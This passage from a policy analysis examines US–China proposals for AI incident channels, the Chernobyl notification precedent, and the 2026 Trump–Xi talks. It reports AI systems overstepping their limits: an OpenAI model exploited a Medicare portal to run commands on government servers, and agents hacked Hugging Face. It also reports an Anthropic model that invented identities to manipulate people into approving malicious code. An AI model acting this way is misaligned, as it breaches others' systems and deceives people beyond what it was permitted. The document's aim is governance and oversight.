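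Jiang's May paper also proposes that neither country put nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles, starting with those deployed around Taiwan and in the South China Sea. The two countries would follow agreed procedures after accidents with unmanned equipment, perhaps modelled on investigations of airliner crashes. He recommends new hotlines that would keep working if an attack cut off power and ordinary communications. Each would be a reasonable topic for talks, but he gives no draft wording for any of them.

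### Designs for an incident channel

Participants in several dialogues have noticed that governments lack a routine for reporting AI accidents to each other. Chinese and European experts worked through a scenario in which a military AI system misidentifies a civilian ship. They listed the lack of standard communication procedures between countries among their main concerns, according to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls for stronger channels for "major AI incidents". Kahl's list includes a shared classification of incidents and standard procedures for when military AI has unintended effects.

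The most detailed public design comes from outside the dialogues. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, present provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They find four weaknesses in the lines that already exist:

- **Speed.** The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call.
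- **Expertise.** The people on the line may not understand an AI incident well enough to judge how serious it is.
- **Protocols.** The two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents.
- **Resilience.** Calls tend to fail during political disputes, when they matter most.

Karson and Koh would therefore place the new channel in civilian agencies. In the US, the State Department could run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models for the government. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Officials would exchange technical facts voluntarily and use the channel regularly between emergencies to check that it works.

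Their definition of an incident is the clearest in these papers. An incident is a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or tampered with, and so endangers life or property in a way that needs an urgent, large-scale response. Because the event must be discrete, a slow decline in a model's performance would not count.

Two of the exclusions are more awkward. Governments would not use the channel to discuss who was responsible for an incident, and they would handle clearly hostile acts by states elsewhere. These limits keep the conversation technical, but nobody may know in the first hour whether an incident is hostile. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese port, officials in Beijing would first want to know whether the US government had sent it. The rules should at least allow a government to say that it had not authorised an action.

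Jiang's military hotline is better suited to that question, because the armed forces would know whether one of their own systems was involved. Civilian officials would be more useful if a company's model had escaped its controls. The US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center already combines both kinds of staff, with a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. Karson and Koh mention it as a model but would make the deputy an AI expert. A military liaison officer could be added at little cost.

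Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a lighter option, in which the two governments would regularly compare how they assess and reduce particular risks and might promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened. Officials could set this up almost immediately, but each government would decide for itself what is urgent. Washington and Beijing will face the same choice between a general promise and a detailed procedure for the channel they announced in September 2026.

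In July 2025, Concordia AI and five research institutes from China, Britain and the United States held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. People from companies, universities, think tanks and international organisations took part under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The organisers' newsletter describes no agreed procedures. The workshop may have given people in several countries contacts to call in a crisis, but it did not give officials a written procedure. The Chatham House Rule would have allowed the organisers to publish a draft without names.

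### How the Medicare breach would have fared

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model researching healthcare costs entered a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Without a password, it got the server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post based on press reports and OpenAI's own account, adds that the model reached four government systems in all.

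The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI says the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Both the company and the government say there is no evidence that it reached patients' records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking in late September.

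The delay caused most of the anger, and Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing old training and evaluation activity | About 58 |
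| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff, who check the inbox once a day, read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency tells Australia's signals intelligence service | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

OpenAI wrote to the agency 84 days after the breach, having known about it for roughly 26 days. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have brought the letter forward by about 25 days, but would not have shortened the 58 days in which nobody had noticed the breach. To shorten that period, developers would have to monitor their models during training and evaluation as well as after release.

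The proposals would have helped very little:

| Text | Would it have required notice? | To whom? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice statement | Possibly, depending on how governments defined an incident | National authorities, which would inform each other | No deadline |
| Sisson's and Jiang's September proposals | No, because they concern conflict between the United States and China | The other country's military, through Jiang's hotline | Fast enough to prevent retaliation |
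| Karson and Koh's channel | No, because notice is voluntary and the breach was too small | The Chinese government | Not applicable |
| China–Europe dialogue summary | No, it only recommends exchanging information about incidents | Other governments | "Timely" |

If the portal had belonged to China's health ministry, Karson and Koh's channel would have connected the right governments, but the breach still would not have needed an urgent, large-scale response. American officials could have mentioned it in a routine exchange, if they had known about it. None of these texts sets a deadline for a company to tell its own government about a breach, and until the company does, the government has nothing to pass on.

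California's 2025 law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. But it defines such incidents mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not have covered this one either. A lower threshold would bring in many trivial reports. It might be better to require a short notice whenever a model enters another organisation's systems without permission, and a full report only if the damage is serious.

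The Australian side also lost time. The warning went to a general inbox, and the intelligence service did not hear about it for five days. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, and says Altman did not mention the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays and worries in Canberra that emails and text messages later revealed. A named contact on duty day and night could have prevented some of this, and a government can appoint one without negotiating with anyone.

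### What if nobody answers?

In February 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, and the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, says China's military did not connect the call. Karson and Koh report that calls on the leaders' hotline also went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in 2001.

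According to AsiaOne, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that Chinese officials do not want to talk to Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days or longer. Junior officers have little freedom to act before then, so a new hotline would face the same delay even if it were faster.

Karson and Koh propose running the channel through civilian agencies, which they expect to be less sensitive to political shocks, and keeping it busy with routine messages. Regular use would help modestly. If the two sides exchanged a message every week, each would know who was on duty, and a sudden silence would be a warning. The choice of civilian agencies is less convincing because Freeman's explanation applies to the whole Chinese system, so a regulator in Beijing may be just as reluctant as a general to speak before the leadership has decided.

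Another reply is that an AI incident may reverse the roles. In 2023 the Americans wanted an explanation from China, whereas a government whose AI system had malfunctioned would be calling to give one, so the other side would have good reason to listen. The Belgrade bombing weakens this argument, because the Americans had caused the damage and Chinese leaders still did not take the call.

A written notice would avoid part of the problem, because it can help even if nobody replies. The two leaders could also agree in advance that duty officers may confirm receipt without commenting on the contents, so the officers would not have to wait for the leadership to settle on a position. This seems the most promising answer to Freeman, although an angry enough government could forbid even a confirmation.

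The recipient would still have to decide whether to believe the notice. A government that had launched a real attack could call it an accident to delay retaliation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, who replied to Sisson in the earlier dialogue paper, wants crisis channels to include technical ways to tell a failure from a hostile act. For example, the sender could supply the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, though the sender could forge both. Kahl adds that someone might use AI to fake the call itself, and proposes agreed methods for verifying voices and text.

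A channel is also of little use in the fastest emergencies. If two automated cyber defence systems each take two seconds to respond to the other, they will exchange 150 actions in the five minutes it takes to find an interpreter and place a call. Rules requiring human approval for the most dangerous actions would have to slow the exchange before a hotline could help, so Jiang's proposals work better together than separately.

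Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats such channels as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, without enforcement or verification, that reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. By that standard, a line that works in half of all crises is worth having, as long as neither government relies solely on it.

### The treaty that followed Chernobyl

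Governments have agreed before on rules for reporting dangerous accidents quickly. The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation on 28 April. Moscow announced the accident that evening. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, IAEA members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It entered into force a month later.

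In January 1985 the IAEA published guidelines on which accidents to report, how neighbouring countries should plan together and what information they should exchange. Its staff drew on these guidelines to draft a convention, and government experts negotiated the text in about four weeks in the summer of 1986.

The convention resembles the guidelines most closely in its practical details. A government must name a contact point and report the time, place and nature of an accident, its likely cause, and what it knows about the release and the weather. It must send the basic facts "forthwith" and follow up promptly with more information. A two-step duty like this would have suited the Medicare breach, where the company waited for a complete account before reporting.

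The negotiators left out most of the joint planning, and they had to settle the political questions themselves. They made reporting compulsory for accidents at civilian and military reactors but voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five main nuclear powers said they would report those too. They also avoided a numerical threshold, so a government must report a release that crosses a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State", a phrase that leaves room for argument.

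The guidelines therefore supplied much of the technical content but not the political agreement. They were not binding, so they had not compelled the Soviet government to report the accident in April. They became useful afterwards, when frightened governments wanted to act and could work from them.

Preparation helped governments agree on the notification treaty quickly, but the treaty was also much easier to accept because it only required them to pass on information, not to change how they ran their reactors. They did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, even though the IAEA had published safety codes for reactors since the 1970s. An AI incident channel has the same advantage as the notification treaty, since it would only require governments to share information.

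A government that ignored an AI notification treaty would be less likely to be caught than one that hid a nuclear accident. The Soviet government could not hide Chernobyl for long because the radiation set off alarms in Sweden, but Australia had no such alarm and learned of the breach from OpenAI. Whistleblowers and independent monitoring are therefore more important for AI than they were for nuclear power in 1986.

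### How ready are the emergency plans?

| Question | Venice emergency agreements | What later work and the nuclear convention could add |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is banned or required? | Five measures with no definitions | A definition of an incident from Karson and Koh; limits on attacks on nuclear command from Sisson and Jiang |
| At what threshold? | "Severe" incidents, undefined | An "urgent large-scale response", which would exclude the Medicare breach |
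| By what measurement, and with what error? | Nothing | A call for a shared classification of incidents; no trials of how often officials would misjudge one |
| Who checks, and with what access? | National authorities and an international body, with no list of powers | Suggested agencies to run a channel, but nobody to check whether a notice is true |
| What follows a breach? | Possible loss of access to markets | Nothing for an incident channel, because notice would be voluntary |
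| Is there a text that officials could table? | A public statement | A provisional design, and a nuclear treaty whose articles lawyers could adapt |

The third row matters less here than for the red lines, because a government can send a useful notice before anyone has measured anything. The most urgent gap is in the link between companies and governments. Experts could test a draft rule by replaying the Medicare breach with staff from an AI company and officials from both countries. They would start on the day the company discovers the breach and time how long the warning takes to reach someone who can act.

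## Would Washington and Beijing negotiate on these proposals?

In 2026 the two governments had good reason to look for proposals like these, because a series of incidents raised alarm about AI and Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. The year was only a partial test of how the governments would respond to an AI shock, since none of the incidents did enough damage to force an immediate response. But it gives some evidence of which ideas officials will discuss when the subject becomes urgent.

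### The alarm of 2026

The Medicare breach in June was one of several incidents. Lim and Kok report that in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

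On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. Neither Washington nor Beijing welcomed the idea, and each thought limits on AI would favour the other. Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Yet within two weeks of the essay, the two governments had agreed to regular talks.

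These incidents all involved American models. If an incident channel had existed, all the warnings would have gone from Washington to Beijing. Chinese companies may have had similar incidents without disclosing them publicly, and American officials could lose interest in a channel if only their side admits to accidents.

### May: an agreement to talk

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry then announced that the presidents had agreed to open an AI dialogue between the two governments, but gave no agenda. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, compares this announcement with the fuller account from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary.

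Bessent counted talks on "AI protocols" among the three main achievements of the visit. He said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. The Chinese side did not confirm this timetable, and Bessent did not declare the dialogue established until 20 September, 18 weeks after the visit. If the two governments need four months to arrange talks, they would struggle to negotiate anything in the weeks after a crisis.

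The agreement ended a long gap in formal talks on AI risks between the two governments, which had last met in May 2024. Ryan Hass called that meeting shambolic, but aisafetychina credits it with leading to their agreement later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. A bad first meeting can still lead to a useful promise if the promise is simple enough.

### September: two almost identical texts

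On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does not mention an alert system. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides left chip export controls out of the talks.

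Xi then made a state visit to Washington that ended on 25 September. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that day, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. Both texts establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. No other AI agreement of 2026 has such clear written support from both sides.

ChinaTechNews quotes the two versions, which differ in small ways. The next exchange would take place "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. The White House writes "super intelligence" and says both leaders agreed to the term, while the Chinese text keeps "AI". The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so the difference may be only stylistic. But an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with a simple model could argue that the model was not a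 super intelligence.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. The two governments went from an American proposal to a joint commitment in only five days, probably because they left such details for later. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

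By 10 November, more than six weeks after the announcement, Bessent was still saying that the two countries were setting up the channel. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not cover who would staff it, what they should report or what should happen after an alert.

### November: the meeting in Shenzhen

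Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. China's state news agency reported that Xi called for more coordination against AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation on several subjects, including super intelligence (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The report does not mention the November round of the AI dialogue or any promise about military AI.

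A news summary, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reports that the two leaders agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI, but it does not list them or attribute the phrase to either leader. According to the summary, Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both strongly interested in it.

Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he described an agreement on human involvement in military decisions in a television interview. He worded it in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, covers the interview.

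These three rules are different. If an automatic gun on a warship shoots down an incoming missile before anyone can react, it breaks the first rule, because a machine made a military decision alone, but the action is too small to break the other two. Under the third rule, a general could launch an operation and leave every later decision to AI. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who watches a screen is arguably involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

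### Which ideas did the governments take up?

| Step in 2026 | Written record | What American officials added | Closest text from the dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China's announcement of an AI dialogue, without an agenda | Keeping powerful models from non-state actors | The London statement on misuse |
| New York and Washington, September | Matching texts on a dialogue and an incident channel | Notice of incidents that could affect national security | The Venice emergency agreements; Xiao Qian's call for incident channels |
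| Bessent's speech, 10 November | No joint text | Assessing advanced models before release; human authority over important decisions | The Ditchley and London statements on testing |
| Shenzhen, November | China's report of Xi's remarks on human control | Human involvement in military decisions | The Brookings–Tsinghua consensus on human control |

Washington and Beijing have clearly taken up incident notification. Both also support human control of AI, though only the American side has applied this to military decisions in general. Testing before release is on the American agenda, but EconoTimes found no such item in China's public summary.

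Neither government has announced plans to negotiate on registration, verification or limits on self-improvement. They have not announced talks on DNA screening either, which is surprising because Bessent's stated aim in May was to stop non-state actors. Screening would serve that aim without requiring either country to reveal anything about its AI.

American officials supplied nearly all the detail in the public accounts. This could mean that Washington wanted more than Beijing, that Chinese officials agreed in private but preferred to say little until they had a final text, or that American officials exaggerated. Outsiders can't tell which, so only the September texts are firm evidence of what both sides accepted.

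### Did the scientists' papers influence officials?

The proposals came early enough to have influenced the two governments. On 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called for ways to communicate about AI incidents. Four months later, the two governments announced a channel. The London signatories warned about non-state actors in April, and Bessent named the same threat in May. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had agreed on human control of nuclear weapons by February 2024, months before the two governments did.

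Some of the people involved also had access to officials. Fu Ying, who signed three of the IDAIS statements, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Bessent gave his 10 November speech at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The committee runs its own Track II dialogue, so some of the guests may well have taken part in such a dialogue.

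But none of this proves that a paper changed an official's mind. The passages on AI in the September texts name no dialogue or expert proposal. Bessent presented the incident channel as an American idea, and officials could easily have taken it from the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Bessent's department also had its own reasons to worry about criminals with powerful models. In May it was helping the 11 largest American banks fix weaknesses in their software because of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

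The evidence therefore shows only that the official texts resemble the dialogue texts. Stronger evidence would be an unusual detail that appears first in a dialogue text and then in an official one. For example, the governments might copy the definition of an incident as a "discrete event" from Karson and Koh's think tank design. Historians have this kind of evidence for 1958, when Eisenhower offered to negotiate "on the basis of the experts' report".

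The Chinese experts may have influenced the debate indirectly. According to aisafetychina, their articles help shape discussion in China but do not represent policy. An official who has read the same suggestion in several respectable places will find it easier to accept when an American minister proposes it.

### What China wants

Beijing's main worry is that safety rules would keep it behind American companies. Lim and Kok report that it has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told them that China sees a "zero sum" attitude in Washington as the main problem.

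Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out the worry most fully in May, in an article that aisafetychina summarises. She supports exchanges on incident reports, evaluation methods and early warning, on three conditions. The exchanges must be mutual, so that China isn't "folded passively" into rules that Washington wrote alone. They must concentrate on high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and not become an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific contacts. They must also be open to developing countries.

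American officials have given her some reason for concern. In May Bessent said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI rules and "roll those out to the world". On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Washington does not present these controls purely as safety measures, so China would probably face technology barriers whether or not it took part in safety talks.

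China also prefers wider forums. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports United Nations discussions on an international institution for AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. These positions suit a country that wants allies among developing countries and wants to avoid negotiating alone with a stronger rival.

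Other Chinese experts have suggested ways around these problems. Xiao Qian thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and would begin with narrow subjects where both countries share a risk, such as evaluation methods and joint or parallel emergency exercises. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would start from the existing promise on nuclear weapons, work out detailed controls with Washington, and extend the promise to Britain, France and Russia and then to the UN. This sequence is sensible because the two governments wouldn't have to wait for 190 others. The Limited Test Ban Treaty grew similarly, from three negotiating powers to most of the world.

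China could also answer the complaint about foreign rules by proposing its own, such as the thresholds and tests for self-replication already in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework. Doing so would make it harder for American officials to claim that China was avoiding specifics.

### What the United States wants

The Trump administration wants to keep the American lead. Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be talks if China were ahead, and in November he called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that thinks this way will prefer to negotiate while it is ahead, but its rival may want to delay firm limits until it has caught up. The same problem arose in March 1958, when the Soviet government offered to stop nuclear tests just after it had finished a large series.

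The administration also rejects any global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI, according to Stan. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology when he was in Shenzhen.

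This position directly conflicts with parts of the IDAIS texts. The Beijing signatories wanted an international audit of national rules, and the signatories in Venice and Shanghai wanted an international body. But another part of the Venice statement fits both governments' positions well. Developers would show their own country's authorities that their models are safe, so American companies would not answer to a foreign body, nor Chinese companies to Washington. Experts could then compare the two countries' tests without giving anyone power over the results.

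Each government would have to trust the other's tests, and Washington doubts that China would keep its promises. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, "likely" with Beijing's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust may prevent even this.

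Distrust is a good reason not to rely on promises, and it should make verification more attractive. But the administration has not publicly asked for inspections, and because it opposes global governance, it would find an inspectorate like the IAEA hard to accept. The two governments could inspect each other without an international body, but American companies would then have to admit Chinese inspectors. Together, the administration's doubts about unchecked promises and its opposition to the kind of institution that could check them rule out most strong agreements.

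An incident channel avoids this difficulty. Sun argues that it needs no strategic trust, only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agrees that it is easy to achieve but asks whether officials would use it. He also notes that companies have no role in the plan and will keep competing just as hard. Both points are probably right. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding between the governments, but it would not make a dangerous model less likely.

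### Three rival proposals

Officials looking for a text in a crisis would also find proposals from outside the dialogues. The broadest is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter that scientists, former politicians and other public figures launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines that are operational and strongly enforced. They left governments to choose what the lines should forbid, so the letter sets a deadline for negotiations but does not provide a draft agreement.

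The deadline is now less than four weeks away, and governments are almost certain to miss it. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, but the United States has already told the G20 to leave AI alone. The military promise Bessent described has no agreed wording and no enforcement, so it would not meet the standard set by the letter's supporters, though they could count it as a first red line. The deadline may still have helped by giving supporters a date on which to hold governments to account, but a group that wants a treaty by a certain date should also propose wording for it.

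In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a narrower request, that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. This request covers much the same danger as the Beijing red line on self-improvement, but it is easier to accept because a government can fund the tools without promising to use them. It also puts the technical work first, as Eisenhower did when he proposed the 1958 conference. As then, the risk is that governments may later disagree about whether a working tool obliges them to act.

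Amodei's plan is the most specific of the three. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines American legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories. The government could also block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

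A waiting period would be much easier to check than the Beijing line, which depends on judging an AI system's ability and what counts as "approval". An evaluator with access to a company's records would need two dates: when the company finished the model, and when researchers first used it to develop its successor. Lawmakers would still have to define "much stronger", or a company could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

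The wait also has to be long enough for useful tests. Automated tests would fit easily, but trials with human participants can take much longer. In the largest laboratory trial of biological uplift, participants worked for 56 days. A 60-day wait would leave four days to recruit them, train them and analyse the results, and a 90-day wait would leave only 34. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their sessions ended. Tests during the wait could therefore identify a model that was plainly dangerous, but there would be too little time to gather the best available evidence on weapons.

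The main difficulty is that China might not wait. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and a 90-day wait delays each new generation of models by the full 90 days. If only the Americans wait, they lose their lead after two generations, though in practice the loss would be smaller because companies could use some of the time for other research. If both countries wait, the lead stays at six months, which is what Beijing fears.

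Amodei recognises that tighter rules would require cooperation with China, according to ChinaTechNews. But he wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger", so Beijing has little reason to see him as a neutral author. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The head of a leading company could indeed benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to follow. That is a reason to examine who pays for each measure, but it does not show that a wait would be useless.

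### What would each side have to give up?

The positions of the two governments make it possible to sort the proposals by their costs, beginning with the cheapest.

| Proposal | Main cost to Washington | Main cost to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Admitting failures by American companies | Letting officials respond before the leadership has decided |
| DNA screening | Duties for its biotechnology companies | The same |
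| Human approval of major military actions | Some speed in a war | The same |
| Testing before release, by each country at home | Government power over American companies' release dates | Delays for companies that are trying to catch up |
| No attacks on AI in nuclear command | A possible military target | The same |
| Limits on open-weight models | Less freedom for its own open developers | A valuable way of winning users abroad |
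| Exchange of registration figures | Clues to the size of its lead | Clues to how much computing power it has despite export controls |
| Inspection of data centres | Foreign inspectors near its most valuable models | Foreign inspectors near sites it may want to hide |
| Limits on self-improvement | Slower work in its most automated laboratories | A possible way to catch up |

The first three proposals place similar burdens on both sides and barely affect their AI industries, which helps explain why the two that governments discussed in 2026 both come from this group. DNA screening belongs in the same group, and governments probably left it out of the talks more because they overlooked it than because their interests conflict.

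A proposal may also be easy to accept because compliance is hard to check. Washington and Beijing could readily promise human approval for military actions, partly because neither could tell whether the other was keeping the promise. An intelligence agency that can photograph a new missile can't see whether an officer approved a target. The promise would still be worth having, because commanders who took it seriously would train and equip their forces differently, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who expects the other country to cheat.

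Limits on open-weight models would affect the two countries differently. Chinese companies publish many of the best ones, which are useful to China because it wants influence abroad but can't easily export enough chips to run large services there. Cai's warning about open-source models suggests that Beijing would resist limits. Washington could therefore see the red line on biological uplift as a neutral safety rule, while Beijing could see it as an attack on China's business model. The London signatories' idea of filtering dangerous biology out of training data is a better start, because companies could still publish models trained on the remaining data.

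Even registration would reveal strategic information. If China reported only two training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, American officials might conclude that the chip controls were working and tighten them. They might also tighten them if China reported 20, concluding that chips were getting past the controls. Beijing would therefore have little reason to report truthfully in either case. The two governments could reduce this problem by promising not to use the figures in export decisions, though China would have to trust that promise.

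A trade might help with the proposals that require larger concessions. The United States could sell China more advanced chips if the chips carried location checks or stayed in data centres open to inspectors. But the two governments left chip controls out of the September talks, and Bessent said in November that China was placing few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it may buy with a licence, because it wants to build its own. An offer of chips will lose value as Chinese production improves, and inspectors will find it harder to count chips that never pass through the supply chain they monitor.

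Limits on self-improvement would be the hardest for the two governments to accept, because they would restrict the capabilities both are competing over. An accident could change this if it frightened both governments equally. But if an American laboratory lost control of a self-improving model, Beijing would probably demand limits at once, while Washington might fear that a pause would give China the lead. The outcome could depend on whether American officials believed that Chinese laboratories would stop too, and the two countries currently have no agreed way to check.

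The Miami summit offers a much easier test of both governments' intentions. They could publish a one-page annex to the September agreement that defines an incident, names a contact on each side who is available day and night, and sets a deadline for confirming receipt of a warning. They would not have to reveal a model, admit an inspector or involve the UN.
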